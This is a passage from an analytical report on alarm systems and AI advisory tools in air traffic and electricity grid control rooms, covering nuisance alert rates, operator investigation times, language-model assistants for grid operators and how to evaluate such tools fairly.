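None of these cases led to an operational error, such as letting aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of conflict alerts were so brief that the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it had resolved itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance or unnecessary.

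That figure is nearly twice the 45% that Wickens and colleagues report, largely because the two studies counted different things. An alert can correctly predict that two aircraft will come too close and still be unnecessary if the controller is already turning one of them. The studies may share data, since both cover five centres and Wickens commented on the FAA team's analysis.

The two studies differ more in their advice. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the alert software, but Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because such alerts could make controllers less sensitive to real ones. The field data don't show that this had happened, but a sample of 607 could easily miss a failure that happens once in 10,000, and the FAA had asked for the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded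 properly to alerts. Each needless alert also interrupts someone's work, even if it never leads controllers to ignore a real one. Reducing nuisance alerts therefore makes sense, but more to save attention than as a proven way to prevent missed warnings.

Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest a "snooze" function for this, in which a hidden alert returns automatically if the situation meets further criteria. A control-room tool could do the same with advice that an operator has dismissed. If the operator rejects a leak diagnosis at a tank level of 70%, the diagnosis could reappear at 60%, shown with the new reading that justifies it.

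### Low alarm rates with almost no true alarms

An alarm system can stay far below the target rates in the alarm standards and still be very poor, so alarm rate alone is not enough to judge an AI warning tool. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports 315 conflict alerts in 11 months in West African upper airspace, of which 313 were false. That is about one alert a day, while the rate that the standards recommend for process plants is about 144 a day.

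Two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers neglect them. Even if controllers had responded to both, they could still be missing as many as 78% of true alerts in the long run, because people who respond to only 22% of them have about a 5% chance of responding to two in a row. Similarly, a plant that installs an AI tool for rare faults can find out within months how often the tool gives false warnings, but it may take decades to find out how operators respond to true ones.

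### What an alarm costs an operator in time

*Human-Centred Information Visualisation for Improved Situational Awareness & Critical Decision Making* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed measurements of how operators investigate alarms. The researchers worked with AEMO, which operates Australia's main electricity grids and markets. Two operators wore eye-tracking glasses during training scenarios at a workstation with seven screens. The researchers also observed the live control room and held a workshop on future designs.

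One operator spent 2.5 minutes investigating an alarm and 6.5 minutes on a task that combined an alarm with limits on the network. Both times, the operator started with the alarm summary, then went to the grid diagram, the market system and the control system. At 2.5 minutes per alarm, an operator could investigate four in ten minutes, but an alarm flood starts at ten alarms in that time.

The figure comes from one person in training, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests where AI could save time without diagnosing anything. If software collected the relevant readings from all four systems when an alarm went off, the operator could skip much of the searching and still make the judgement. A wrong choice of readings would also be easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis, because the operator would see what was missing.

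The two operators looked at different applications at different times, even during the same three minutes of a scenario. A designer therefore can't assume that every operator will see advice that always appears on the same screen. Goodwin and colleagues think their findings apply to control rooms in other countries and industries. That is reasonable for their general complaint that operators have to piece together information from badly connected systems, but two people are too few to show how operators typically work.

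In *Being in Control*, Svensson (2025) used interviews and a questionnaire to study how the changes experts expected in the power system would affect operators' work. The answers are therefore better evidence of what people in the industry anticipate than of how operators use a particular tool.

### AI assistants for grid operators

Developers are building assistants that go beyond GridOptions' list of strategies. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes eGridGPT, a language-model project at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. It includes an alarm dashboard, SEA-IT, which is meant to add context to raw data and guide operators in real time. The model runs on the organisation's own computers because utilities' security rules discourage sending grid data to a cloud service.

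Choi notes that confidentiality agreements keep utilities' data out of reach for training, and that extreme events may be unlike anything in a model's training data. The grid also follows physical laws, whereas a language model produces what is probable, so Choi proposes combining AI with a "digital twin", a simulation of the grid. In principle, the simulation could check a suggested action before the operator sees it, much as GridOptions recalculates its shortlist. But a simulation can't check whether the model has interpreted the situation correctly, and it would have repeated the error about the missing 70 MW.

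The German research organisation Fraunhofer offers an assistant called GridCompanion. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports that it simplifies analyses for control-room staff without exposing sensitive data or interfering with grid operation. In July 2026 it was running in Fraunhofer's control-systems laboratory. These are the developer's claims about the product rather than measurements of how operators use it.

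Choi gives no figures for how often the alarm dashboard is right or how operators respond to it. Such figures matter even when the error rate is modest. At the recommended alarm rate, a 12-hour shift has 72 alarms. An assistant that explained them all with 94% accuracy, the level that Bye rejects for nuclear control, would get about four wrong. Before using one, a utility could run it for a few months without showing operators its output, compare its explanations with what engineers later found, and record whether each statement linked to a live reading.

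### Why records of use don't show benefit

Even good records from a deployed tool can mislead, because operators choose when to use it. Suppose congestion is forecast on 100 days out of 300, and operators open GridOptions only on those days. Overloads then occur on 20 of the 100 days with the tool and 10 of the 200 days without it. The tool seems to quadruple the risk of an overload, from 5% to 20%. But if overloads would have occurred on 40 of those 100 days without the tool, it has halved the risk.

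Conversely, a tool will look better than it is if only the most skilled operators choose to use it. TenneT's evaluation avoided part of this problem by including every user, but it did not compare them with operators planning without the tool.

A grid company could get a fair comparison by making the tool available on only half of the days with forecast congestion, chosen at random. Operators managed without it before, so this would probably be safe if they could still call it up in an emergency. The company would need about 80 days with the tool and 80 without to detect a fall in overloads from 40% of days to 20%, and a congested grid might have that many within a year or two. Collecting 160 cases of a disturbance that happens once in ten years would take 1,600 years at one site, so researchers will have to keep studying such disturbances in simulators.
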